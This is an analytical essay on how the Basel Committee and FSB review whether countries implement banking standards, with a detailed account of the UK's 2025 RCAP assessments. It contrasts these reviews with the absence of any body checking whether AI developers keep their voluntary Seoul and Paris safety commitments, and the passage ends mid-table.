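# Reviewing countries in Basel and reviewing companies in AI: who checks whether commitments are kept

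## Standards for regulators and commitments signed by companies

Central banks and supervisors negotiate international banking standards, governments turn them into national rules, and officials from other countries check whether each government has done so. In artificial intelligence (AI), most safety promises are signed by the companies that build general-purpose models at or near the most capable level, called developers here. No public body regularly publishes an assessment of each developer against what it signed. Anyone adapting the banking reviews to AI has to address this difference first, because governments and companies promise different things, and outsiders need different evidence to check whether they kept those promises.

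### Two bodies without legal power

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets the main international standards for bank regulation, such as how much capital a bank must have to absorb losses. Its members are central banks and authorities that supervise banks directly. There are 45 of them from 28 jurisdictions (countries, or blocs such as the EU, that make their own bank rules), according to *International organizations* by Poland's financial regulator, the KNF. Senior officials from the members, typically heads of banking supervision or deputy governors of central banks, meet about three times a year and decide by consensus. A small secretariat in Basel, mostly staff on loan from the members, does the preparatory work. Commercial banks have no seat, but they can comment on drafts like anyone else, because the Committee must consult the public on every new standard, normally for 90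 days.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) covers a wider field. By its own account, it began in April 2009 as the successor to the Financial Stability Forum, which had a mandate from the G7. After the financial crisis, the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, wanted a stronger institution to coordinate national authorities and specialised standard setters. The Basel Committee is one of these standard setters and a member of the FSB. The FSB has 70 member institutions, according to its 2024–25 report, which the business association EACCNY reposted. They are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 25 jurisdictions, and ten international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The FSB lists Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, as its chair. Its members also decide by consensus, and companies attend only the sessions to which the chair invites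 them.

Neither the Basel Committee nor the Financial Stability Board (FSB) can compel anyone to act. In its charter, the Basel Committee (2018) disclaims any "formal supranational authority" and accepts that its decisions have no legal force. Article 23 of the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (FSB 2012) provides that the charter creates no legal rights or obligations. The Articles of Association that the FSB (2013) adopted when it became an association under Swiss law also allow members to recuse themselves from policy work that does not fit their legal or policy frameworks.

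Members of the Basel Committee make two promises that are not legally binding: to put its standards into effect at home within an agreed time, and to undergo reviews of whether they have. FSB member jurisdictions promise much the same, including to accept periodic peer reviews, which are carried out by bodies of the same kind as the one under review. The FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* calls these reviews "an obligation of membership". A government that joins has therefore agreed to be reviewed before anybody knows what the reviewers will find, so it cannot easily claim that a later review is an unfair surprise.

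### From a Basel standard to a single bank

A Basel standard, such as the leverage ratio (a minimum for a bank's capital relative to its total exposures), reaches a bank in three steps. First, the Basel Committee agrees on the text. Second, each jurisdiction writes the standard into its own law or regulations, through its own rule-making process and by the Committee's deadline. The requirements become binding only at this step. The standard is a minimum, so a jurisdiction may be stricter, and if it has to depart from the wording, it should aim for the nearest equivalent in effect. Third, the national supervisor applies the domestic rule to each bank it supervises.

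Banks do not sign the Basel standards. A bank must obey its national law, and if it falls short, its national supervisor deals with it, not the Basel Committee. In its charter, the Committee does expect full implementation by its members "and their internationally active banks", but it can hold a bank to that expectation only through the bank's own government. To the extent that this arrangement works, it is because the people who agree the standard come from the institutions that write or enforce the domestic version, so a head of supervision who joins a consensus in Basel has the power to act on it at home.

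The Committee's best-known review, the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), covers the middle step. In this jurisdiction-level review, which began in 2012, experts from other members check whether a government's rules match the agreed standard. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) expressly excludes the effectiveness of supervision, although a separate IMF and World Bank programme does take supervisory practice into account. The national supervisor is responsible for firm-level review, which checks whether one company does what a rule or its own promise requires. The Committee can leave individual banks out of its grading because these supervisors already have the legal powers and the responsibility to examine them, though how well they do so is a fair question.

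### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. "Frontier" here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing models. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States; Cohere from Canada; Mistral AI from France; Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

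Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In this document, a developer sets out which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. AGORA's unofficial copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. In the first five, which concern risk, a company promises to assess the risks of its models across their whole life, including before release. It also promises to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to monitor how close its models come to them. It will explain how it plans to stay below the thresholds and what it will do if it reaches one, and it will keep investing in its ability to do all this. The sixth paragraph covers internal governance, meaning roles, responsibilities and enough resources.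 The last two cover openness to outsiders.

In the extreme case, a company that signs the commitments promises not to develop or deploy a model at all, but the company itself decides when that case has arrived. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed this promise when the governments announced it. The company chooses the risk threshold, with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government "as appropriate". It also measures how far its model is from the threshold and judges whether its safeguards bring the risk back down. If it later changes its approach, it must explain the change publicly, but nobody has to approve it.

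The paragraphs on openness leave companies similar discretion. Signatories will publish how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society, and the text assigns no one else to make that judgement. They should give more detailed information to their home governments or another trusted body, again "as appropriate", but a government that receives it has no duty to assess it or publish anything. Under the eighth paragraph, each company will explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess whether it follows its own framework, so a company could comply by stating that none do.

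The Seoul text includes one useful requirement that a reviewer could hold a framework to. Under its closing note, it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. The note does not specify who would make that assessment.

Even the simplest check, whether a company has published a framework, was done voluntarily by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) lists twelve companies with a published framework as of December 2025, ten months after the summit in France. All twelve are Seoul signatories. The other eight signatories are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. Some of these may have published a framework since, or published something that METR did not count as one. A body responsible for deciding such cases would have had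 to say which. It is much harder to check whether the twelve companies follow the frameworks they published.

Earlier commitments had fared similarly. At the first of these summits, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. The following April, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The White House had also obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed them on what each had disclosed publicly, and found an average of 53%. They acknowledge that a low score may mean only that a company disclosed little. Their stronger criticism is that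 nobody created a mechanism to monitor the commitments or report progress to the public. In both cases, reporters and academics did the checking on their own initiative, without any right to information from the companies.

Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the Seoul commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post from the same period, also welcomed the commitments but was less hopeful on this point, saying that people paid almost no attention to what the existing safety documents contained or whether companies were following them. The two views are compatible, because publishing commitments allows people to judge companies but doesn't ensure that anyone does.

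### The Paris Call

The latest such text is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France presented on 9 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that six countries signed it (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain), along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google and Meta, which had both signed at Seoul. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power.

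The declaration's wording supports the complaint as it applies to developers. In the version published on Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down. They also commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but the same sentence qualifies this twice, first with "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and later with "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that allows no outside testing today could argue that its existing practice is the standard. The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. It cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork but does not state which companies had kept them.

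In another passage, which is closer to banking practice, the signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. This roughly matches the second and third steps of the Basel chain. But it depends on national authorities having such standards and the staff to oversee compliance, and no government undertakes in the declaration to put either in place by any date. The "we" in the passage also covers both presidents and chief executives, so it is hard to tell who would be at fault if compliance failed.

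Published copies of the Paris declaration differ on who signed it and what it covers. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and notes that the list is open and changing. The Dutch government's page, dated a day later, lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Yet Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported that Japan's prime minister had not signed. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) name transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification as the areas in need of immediate results, but the Canadian copy leaves out verification. New signatures may explain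 some of the differences in names, but not this difference in wording. A reviewer would have to settle both the signatories and the text before starting work.

### The missing links

AI commitments are voluntary, but so are Basel standards when the Committee agrees them, so being voluntary does not by itself explain any weakness in AI commitments. The difference is that a bank regulator who agrees to a standard can then help to impose it on dozens of banks, whereas a developer that signs a commitment can bind only itself.

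The first link of the banking chain, an agreed text, has a counterpart in AI, though the signatories are the companies it is meant to restrain. The second link is missing from the Seoul text, in which no government promises to write the commitments into law. Some jurisdictions have passed laws on AI developers, the best known being the EU's AI Act, but these impose their own duties and do not turn the Seoul promises into rules. The third link is also missing, since no supervisor has the task of applying the Seoul text to each signatory.

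Promises of this sort may be a stage on the way to regulation. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said in 2024 that the Seoul commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic rules, and Bengio said that regulation would have to accompany them. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and can work across very different legal systems. These points may be right, but two and a half years after Seoul, the text on offer in Paris was another declaration, and a stage that lasts that long needs a way to check whether companies keep their promises.

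The Basel review could not be copied directly to check AI companies' commitments, because it reviews jurisdictions on what their governments have promised, and the promises at Seoul came from companies. Governments did sign at Paris, and reviewers could ask whether each has opened the confidential channels for whistleblowers that policy makers promised there. That would be useful to know, but it would not show whether OpenAI or Mistral AI had kept its commitments.

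A review of a company's commitments could compare its framework with the Seoul commitments, much as Basel's experts compare a country's regulations with a standard. It could also compare the company's conduct with its own framework, which is closer to what a bank supervisor does and requires access to internal information. Choosing the reviewer is no easier. Basel's peer reviewers are public officials who share an interest in a level playing field, while an AI developer's peers are its competitors. The developer's home government may lack the staff or the legal power, and the academics and nonprofits who have done most of the checking so far see only what the company chooses to show.

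## How the Basel Committee grades a country's bank rules

In an RCAP assessment, the assessors look for deviations, which are points where a jurisdiction's rules fall short of a Basel standard. They estimate how much each deviation matters and propose a grade. The Basel Committee published the current edition of its handbook for these assessments on 3 December 2025. On the same day it released two reports on the United Kingdom that completed the previous round. *Assessment of Basel NSFR regulations* (2025) covers the net stable funding ratio (NSFR), which limits how far a bank can rely on funding that might disappear within a year. *Assessment of Basel large exposures regulations* (2025) covers the limits on how much a bank may have at stake with a single counterparty. Both assessments began under the previous handbook, but the basic steps have changed little, so the UK reports show how most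 of the current handbook's rules work in practice.

Under the new handbook, work starts about twelve months before a report comes out, compared with about nine months under the Basel Committee's *Handbook for Jurisdictional Assessments* (2022). Preparation, assessment and review take roughly three months each. Actual assessments can take much longer. The UK's began in May 2024 and took 19 months, including eight in the assessment phase.

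### Preparation

The jurisdiction under review first has to fill in a self-assessment table from the Committee's secretariat, comparing its own rules with the standard, and explain which of its legal documents bind banks. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that writes and enforces bank rules, spent six months on this. The assessors don't have to accept the answers, but the table saves them from searching an unfamiliar legal system for the rule that corresponds to each Basel paragraph.

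The Committee's Secretary General appoints a Team Leader, typically a Committee member or an official of similar rank. The secretariat then consults the leader and picks the assessors from a roster of experts. A team typically has four assessors besides the leader and reviews several jurisdictions at once for the leverage ratio, but has six and reviews only one jurisdiction for risk-weighted assets (a bank's assets, counted more heavily the riskier they are). Assessors must be independent of the jurisdiction under review. Kentaro Tamura of the Bank of Japan led the UK team, with one expert each from the authorities of South Africa, Hong Kong, Singapore and Sweden. These five people produced both reports, with support staff from the Bank of Japan and the secretariat.

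The leader and the jurisdiction next agree on a scoping note, which fixes the standards under review, the timetable and the sample of banks. The jurisdiction has little room to negotiate the scope, because the handbook lists the chapters of the Basel Framework that each type of assessment covers. Two kinds of difference do not affect the grade. The first is a choice that a standard leaves to national authorities, which the reviewers record in the report without judging. The second is a difference based only on the Committee's published answers to frequently asked questions, which can clarify a provision but cannot be the sole basis for a deviation.

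Excluding these answers can hide a large gap. Under one of them, a bank that makes a loan with no fixed end date against securities should normally hold stable funding for 100% of the loan. The PRA's reporting instructions imply 0% or 15%, depending on the collateral. The assessors recorded this in the Basel Committee's stable funding report as an "observation", which does not affect the grade.

The sampled banks should normally hold at least 60% of the banking assets of all banks subject to the standard. The secretariat can advise on the choice, so that neither side picks convenient banks. The UK sample was HSBC, Barclays, Standard Chartered, Lloyds, Goldman Sachs UK and NatWest, which together held 65.8% of the assets of the country's internationally active banks. Assessors use the sample to estimate how a deviation affects banks' reported figures, not to check whether the banks obey the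 rules.

### Line-by-line comparison

Two assessors cover each part of the standard. The first compares the domestic rules with the Basel text line by line and flags everything that is not clearly compliant. The second removes items from that list where the wording differs but the outcome is the same or nearly the same. The shorter list goes back to the jurisdiction with requests for explanations and data.

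The Committee calls this the four-eyes principle, but the two assessors have different jobs. The second assessor normally doesn't reread the regulations in full, so the check is good at removing false alarms but weaker at catching what the first assessor missed. The handbook's advice to include doubtful cases at this stage partly makes up for this weakness.

Assessors count only binding documents. Under the seven criteria, which include these four, a document must be public, banks and supervisors must regard it as binding, courts must be likely to uphold it, and failing to comply must have the same practical effect as breaking a law. If non-binding documents counted, a jurisdiction could claim compliance by citing guidance that its banks are free to ignore. The UK had never been assessed separately from the EU, so the assessors had to decide whether the PRA's rulebook qualified. They read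 the law and met with banks, which treated the rulebook as fully binding.

Once the assessors have a list of possible deviations, they discuss it with the authorities, in person if the team leader thinks a visit is worthwhile. They can also meet rating agencies, analysts and banks, and can meet the banks without the regulator present.

### Measuring what a deviation does

The materiality of a deviation depends on its effects rather than its wording. Assessors consider how it affects financial stability and fair competition between banks from different countries. Where possible, they calculate how the deviation changes the ratios that the sample banks report. Otherwise, they use their judgement, taking into account how many banks the deviation affects, how much business it covers, and whether a Basel provision is missing entirely or only in part. They also consider whether a deviation that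 is harmless today has a reasonable chance of becoming significant within three years, and under what realistic scenario.

The assessors based one finding in the Basel Committee's large exposures report on the forward-looking test. Basel limits a bank's exposures to one counterparty to 25% of its Tier 1 capital, the capital best able to absorb losses. UK rules let exposures in the trading book, where banks hold assets they mean to trade, reach 500% of Tier 1 capital for up to ten days. Excesses that lasted longer could total up to 600%. No bank had used this exception in the previous two years, and earlier excesses had never exceeded 7% of Tier 1 capital. The assessors still classed the deviation as potentially material because every UK bank could use it in a crisis to build up dangerous exposures.

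Missing data was harder to treat consistently. UK rules did not contain Basel's detailed instructions for measuring certain derivatives in the trading book. The effect was negligible at the sample banks that supplied figures, but one bank with potentially large holdings could not quantify part of it, and the assessors cited this gap when they called the deviation potentially material. The UK also exempted some payment and settlement exposures for up to five days, while Basel exempts only exposures between banks within a single day. The PRA could not supply data to assess the effect, and public sources were not detailed enough. Yet the assessors judged this deviation not material, because the exposures are brief and supervisory reports showed no breach of the limit. Each decision is defensible on its own, but the Committee expects a "conservative view" of deviations that might become material,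 and careful assessors can evidently apply that phrase differently.

### Four grades

The Basel Committee grades each component of a standard and the jurisdiction's implementation as a whole, using the same scale for both. The leverage ratio standard has four components, and the risk-weighted assets standard has eight.

| Grade | Combined effect of the deviations on financial stability or fair international competition |
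|---|---|
| Compliant | None, or there are no deviations |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the jurisdiction has not adopted the standard |

Until 2025 the third grade was called "materially non-compliant". The EU's capital rules received that grade in 2014, as GlobalCapital reported in *Regulator Says EU Messed Up Capital Rules*. The new name, with the word "partially", sounds milder than the definition, which requires a significant effect. To prevent confusion, especially between the two lowest grades, the Committee's press releases now state where a grade stands on the scale. For the UK, the Basel Committee (2025) described "largely compliant" as "one notch below the highest overall grade".

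### Keeping the grade honest

Several of the handbook's provisions make it harder for a jurisdiction to get a better grade than its rules deserve. The simplest is that stricter rules in one area do not make up for a deviation in another. For example, the assessors gave the UK no credit for applying its stable funding rules to many banks that are not internationally active, which Basel doesn't require. If such trades were allowed, a country could replace a minimum requirement that its banks find expensive with one that costs them nothing.

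Assessors first derive a preliminary grade from the combined effect of the deviations they can measure. They then consider the deviations they cannot measure, which can lower the grade but not raise it. They may not average the two groups, so vague and harmless deviations cannot offset a serious measurable one.

For the overall grade, assessors calculate the measurable effect of removing all the deviations at once, because adding up their separate effects can understate the total. The risk-weighted asset standards include an output floor, which stops a bank's own risk models from producing a figure too far below what the standard formulas would give. If a country has made several of those formulas too lenient, correcting any one of them might leave the floor below the bank's own figure, so each deviation looks harmless, but correcting all of them could raise the floor above that figure.

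The overall grade should also be no more than one notch above the lowest component grade. A jurisdiction with one partially non-compliant component can expect "largely compliant" at best. The Committee calls this a "soft expectation" and lets assessors use their judgement, but they must explain any new consideration that affects the final grade.

The last of these safeguards is that a jurisdiction is graded non-compliant by default if it has not published final rules for every applicable component by a set date. The date was 1 January 2026 for the leverage ratio and is 1 January 2028 for risk-weighted assets. The Committee posts the default grade in its online summary of grades. Once the jurisdiction publishes its final rules, the Committee changes the grade to "to be determined" until the assessment is complete. Without this rule, a government could delay a bad grade by not finishing its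 regulations.

In the previous round, a country could adopt rules late without lowering its grade. The UK introduced its stable funding rules in January 2022, four years after Basel's deadline, and the assessors recorded the delay as an observation that did not affect the grade. The default grade is tougher, but it applies late. According to the Basel Committee, the final Basel III standards were due to take effect on 1 January 2023, with some elements phased in over five years, so the default date for risk-weighted assets falls only at the end of the phase-in. At the end of September 2025, the revised credit risk standards were in force in about 80% of member jurisdictions, and the revised market risk standards in fewer than 40%.

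The United States could be the most prominent case. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described the American changes to risk-weighted assets as proposals. The Basel Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* (2025) lists the US report on this standard for the second quarter of 2029. If the American rules are not final by the start of 2028, the country could have the lowest grade for more than a year before its assessors finish.

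### From draft to published report

The jurisdiction receives the draft report, with preliminary grades, about three months before publication. Changes to its rules count only if made by the cut-off date, which follows within weeks. The jurisdiction usually learns the preliminary findings some time before that date, so it can amend its rules and improve its grade. It can also ask for a later cut-off date, but it needs a strong reason, such as a binding amendment that would make a material difference, and the extension is normally limited to one quarter.

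The Basel Committee's large exposures report, which had a cut-off date of 31 July 2025, illustrates both sides of this rule. On 17 July the PRA published final amendments that, among other things, removed an exemption for exposures to the UK's deposit guarantee scheme and stopped banks from using property as collateral to reduce their reported exposures. The assessors counted these changes even though they would not take effect until January 2026, because a short transition period is acceptable. The PRA had also consulted banks on abolishing the trading-book exception but had not made a final rule, so the assessors judged the exception as it stood.

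Jurisdictions can comment on the draft and have their views printed in a separate section. The assessors should be ready to explain how they handled the main comments, but under the handbook the report must not become a matter of negotiation.

A Review Team of three or four people then reads the draft. Its members are independent of both the jurisdiction and the assessors, and include a senior member of the secretariat. They consider whether the grades are in proportion to the deviations and consistent with earlier reports. For the UK review, the members came from the Swiss, American and Korean authorities and the secretariat. The Committee's policy group also gets the draft, without the grades, and discusses it only if there is a problem of method or interpretation. The jurisdiction or one of the teams can take a dispute to a Peer Review Board, which normally consists of the Committee's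 chair, its Secretary General and the co-chairs of the policy group.

The Basel Committee approves the report by consensus. The member from the assessed jurisdiction can comment at the meeting but has no part in the decision. If the other members cannot fully agree, footnotes record the minority's views, so an ally of the jurisdiction can dissent without necessarily blocking the report. The Committee then publishes the report with the jurisdiction's reply.

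The grades are meant to describe how closely a country's rules match a standard, but people also read them as a ranking. When the Basel Committee found Korea's leverage ratio rules compliant in October 2026, 이 (2026) pointed out in *은행 과도한 빚 막는 한국의 자본규제가 국제 평가서 최고 등급 받았다* that Korea had scored higher than the UK and Canada.

Follow-up is less demanding than the assessment itself. Assessors can list material or potentially material deviations for a later team to re-examine, and that team can raise or lower the old grade. A jurisdiction must report to the secretariat only if it changes its rules, and it can then ask for a better grade without waiting for the next assessment. The secretariat checks the new rules and makes a recommendation. If the Committee agrees, it publishes an updated report beside the original.

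### The UK's stable funding rules

The net stable funding ratio is a fraction:

NSFR = available stable funding ÷ required stable funding

A bank's net stable funding ratio is its available stable funding divided by its required stable funding, and it must be at least 100%. Available funding consists of capital, deposits and other funding, weighted by how likely it is to stay with the bank. To calculate required funding, the bank multiplies each type of asset by a factor, which is low for assets it could quickly turn into cash and high for those it could not. In June 2024 the six British banks in the sample together had £3,275 billion of available stable funding and needed £2,310 billion, a ratio of 141.8%.

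The assessors found 18 deviations: two concerning available funding, two concerning disclosure and 14 concerning required funding. Five of the 14 were material, and in most of these the UK used a lower factor than Basel. For example, a hypothetical bank with £140 of available funding and £100 of required funding under UK rules has a ratio of 140%. Its assets include £20 of short loans to financial companies, secured on assets below the top grade of liquidity. The UK requires 5% stable funding for these loans, or £1, while Basel requires 15%, or £3. Using the Basel factor raises the bank's required funding to £102 and lowers its ratio to about 137.3%.

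That matches the average effect the Basel Committee's stable funding report gives for this deviation. The table shows all five deviations and their effects on the ratio, in percentage points. "Top-grade" assets are the most liquid, such as government securities.

| Item | Basel | UK | Average effect | Effect on worst-hit bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short loans to financial customers against securities below top grade | 15% | 5% | 2.7 | 10.4 |
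| Short loans to financial customers against top-grade securities | 10% | 0% | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Top-grade securities that the bank owns | 5% | 0% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Collateral received on derivatives | Only cash reduces the requirement | Most top-grade assets also do | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| Short trade finance for non-financial customers | 50% | 30% | 0.5 | 2.2 |

The handbook sets no numerical threshold for materiality. In this report, every deviation with an average effect of 0.5 points or more was material, and every measured deviation at 0.2 or below was not. The effects differ greatly between banks, though, and the report does not link them to named banks, so a reader cannot tell whether the 10.4 and the 7.4 belong to the same one.

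A sixth deviation, on derivatives that banks clear for clients, was potentially material. Basel allows a bank to leave matching assets and liabilities out of the ratio if, among other conditions, it merely passes funds through. The PRA let banks exclude these derivatives and argued that a bank could still be a pass-through if it guaranteed its clients' obligations to the clearing house. The assessors disagreed because some of the sample banks had confirmed in interviews that they fully guarantee their clients and would have to pay if a client failed. The PRA provided no figures for this deviation, so the assessors judged it by the potential size of the market.

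The PRA defended most of the material deviations by arguing that the lower factors were prudent, because the assets are easy to sell or the loans are short. It also argued that other major jurisdictions had made similar choices, so following Basel exactly would put British banks at a disadvantage. The assessors acknowledged the point about liquidity but replied that the Committee had considered such matters when it set the factors, and that British banks now had an advantage over banks in countries that did follow the standard. Both sides can be right about competition, since they are comparing British banks with different rivals. Under the method, assessors record a jurisdiction's reasons but don't let them affect the grade. This seems to me the right rule for assessors, because otherwise each country could excuse its deviations by pointing to another's. But if many countries reject the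 same factor, perhaps the Committee should reconsider it.

Three of the four components were compliant. Required stable funding was partially non-compliant, and the overall grade was largely compliant. The grade concerns the rules and not the health of the banks, so it doesn't mean that British banks were short of stable funding. The average effects of the five material deviations add up to 7.5 percentage points, though this total is only rough because the effects interact. Subtracting it from 141.8% still leaves the banks far above the minimum.

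It is harder to see how the assessors derived the overall grade from the components. By the Committee's definitions, the 14 deviations in required funding had a significant effect, yet all 18 deviations together, including those 14, had only a limited one. Perhaps the assessors weighed the weak component against the three good ones. The one-notch expectation permits this, and the UK received the best overall grade it allows. But the report only counts deviations by materiality and gives no combined figure for their effect on the ratio, so an outsider can check most of the findings but cannot reconstruct the final grade. The Committee also adjusted the report after the Peer Review Board made recommendations, but did not disclose them.

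In its published reply, the PRA accepted the overall grade and described the main differences as deliberate choices that supported its legal objectives. It did not offer to change any. The report lists no issues for follow-up, and the UK's assessments in the new round cover the leverage ratio and risk-weighted assets, so nobody is currently due to re-examine the five material deviations.

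## What reviews of countries have changed and what they leave unchecked

Reviews have a mixed record of changing governments' rules. The PRA, for example, accepted its grade for stable funding and kept its rules. In a case like that, the public learns from the review only what the government had already decided to do. The record includes the FSB's reviews as well as the Basel Committee's grades. The FSB reviews many of the same governments, but on a wider range of financial rules and by a different method.

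### The FSB's peer reviews

The FSB began its peer reviews in 2010, and its Standing Committee on Standards Implementation oversees them. The FSB would be in an awkward position if members could decline to take part, because it encourages non-member countries to adopt international standards.

A thematic review covers one subject across the whole membership. As the FSB's *Peer Reviews* explains, the reviewers check whether members have implemented a standard consistently and, where possible, whether the standard has had the intended results. They can also study an area that has no international standard yet and recommend that someone write one. RCAP assessors cannot do this, because they take the Basel text as given.

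A peer review can take up a gap that is already known. In October 2025 the FSB noted that its members had not fully adopted arrangements for funding a large bank in resolution, the process by which authorities restructure or wind down a failing bank. By January 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *FSB 2025 resolution report*, the FSB was planning a peer review of one part of these arrangements, the public money that serves as a backstop. The review came out in October 2026. According to the one-line summary in the FSB's *Reports to the G20*, the reviewers found that further work was needed for resolution to remain a credible option for large systemic banks.

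A country review covers a single member. It usually starts from the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), in which the IMF and the World Bank examine a country's financial system and make recommendations. The FSB's reviewers examine what the authorities have done about the recommendations that matter most for financial stability. They can also add a topical issue that the FSAP did not cover, if it interests both the country and the other members.

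These reviews produce published findings and recommendations but no compliance grade like RCAP's, although people sometimes describe them as compliance ratings. The FSB expressly states that a country review does not assess compliance with international standards. It separately publishes a dashboard of its members' progress on the reforms.

The FSB's reviews give no grade, which makes them harder to report in the news. A newspaper can report that Korea scored higher than Britain, but a recommendation to continue work on resolution funding makes a poor headline. The FSB's reviewers can, however, consider whether a policy works, which RCAP assessors mostly cannot. A country that copied a poor standard perfectly would get the top grade from Basel, while an FSB team could point out that the standard was poor.

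### Amendments before the cut-off date

The best evidence that reviews change rules is that regulators sometimes amend them in the last weeks before an RCAP cut-off date. The PRA, for example, amended its large exposures rules two weeks before the cut-off. The timing suggests that the review had some effect, though perhaps only on when the amendments were made. The PRA could not have designed, consulted on and finished them in two weeks, so it must have begun well before it saw a draft report, and it may have wanted to make them anyway. Even so, a deadline helps officials who favour a change, because they can warn colleagues and banks about the consequences of a delay.

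The PRA was under much the same pressure over stable funding, but it changed none of the material deviations there because it was more determined to keep those rules. This kind of review seems to work best on deviations that nobody feels strongly about, such as leftovers from older law or exemptions that few banks use. Those are worth removing, but other deviations may matter more.

The number of amendments would be a poor measure of what RCAP has achieved. An amendment might correct a definition, or it might close a gap worth billions in capital. A government can also make a dozen small changes and keep the one deviation that its banks care about. To judge the programme by its amendments, one would need to know how material each deviation was before and after, and which changes the government had already planned.

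### The EU's low grade

The EU's grade of December 2014 is the hardest test of the programme so far, because the EU's deviations from the Basel standards were large and deliberate. The assessors examined 14 components of the capital rules and found eight compliant and four largely compliant. Because of the other two, they graded the EU "materially non-compliant" overall, the second-lowest grade.

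The lowest grade, non-compliant, went to counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other party to a derivative will fail to pay. A derivative also loses value when that party becomes less creditworthy, even if it never defaults. Basel III introduced a capital charge for such losses, the credit valuation adjustment (CVA) charge, because the Committee estimated that they had made up about two thirds of banks' counterparty losses in the financial crisis. The EU exempted derivatives with most non-financial companies, pension funds and governments from this charge. European legislators feared that banks would pass the cost on to companies that use derivatives to protect themselves, for example against changes in exchange rates.

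The other component was the approach under which banks use their own models to calculate credit risk. One problem was a discount for loans to small and medium-sized businesses, which multiplied the capital requirement by 0.7619. A loan that needed €10,000 of capital under Basel needed only €7,619 in the EU. The factor is 8 divided by 10.5. Basel III had in effect raised the minimum from 8% to 10.5% of risk-weighted assets by adding a buffer, and the discount cancelled that increase for these loans. The EU also let banks that used their own models for other loans exclude government debt from those models and so treat much of it as risk-free.

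Ten years after the low grade, the EU still had both of the best-known deviations in law. In 2019 it kept the discount for small businesses and extended it to larger loans. When it revised its capital rules again in 2024, it also kept the exemptions from the CVA charge.

Part of the explanation is who writes the rules. The central banks and supervisors that represent Europe in Basel agreed to the standard, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments pass the EU's capital rules, and neither has a seat on the Committee. A bad grade therefore embarrasses the officials who agreed to the standard more than the legislators who departed from it. The PRA writes its own rulebook and can amend it within the period of an assessment. Yet even independent rule-makers can refuse to change their rules in response to a bad grade.

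The grade may still have had some effect. Without it, legislators might have added more exemptions, and nobody can observe a deviation that a government decided not to introduce. The grade also gave critics of the EU's rules an authoritative statement of what was wrong with them. But although the review accurately described the deviations that caused the low grade, it did not get them fixed.

### Active monitoring and incomplete reforms

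In 2025 the FSB began asking a similar question about its own work. South Africa, then president of the G20, requested a review of 15 years of monitoring amid concern that governments' commitment to the reforms was weakening. Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair, led a small group of senior officials that included Ryozo Himino, a deputy governor of the Bank of Japan who also chaired the committee that oversees the monitoring.

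The FSB presented Quarles as an external chair and a sign of its accountability to the G20. He was not very external, because he had previously led the FSB and was working with the chair of the committee under review. But people in that position have little reason to exaggerate failure, so their criticism is more credible than their praise.

The group published its interim findings in the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) on 13 October. It relied on existing reports and did no new monitoring. It concluded that members had not achieved full, timely and consistent implementation, despite active monitoring by the FSB and the standard setters. It also described a worrying trend of delayed or stalled reforms in recent years. The group wrote, "We should ask ourselves why," but left the answer for later.

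Results varied greatly between areas. The FSB monitors its priority reforms more closely and reports on them in more detail. In the table, "bail-in" means making a failing bank's shareholders and creditors bear its losses, and "over-the-counter" derivatives are those that the parties trade directly with each other.

| Area of reform | Priority for monitoring | State of implementation in October 2025 |
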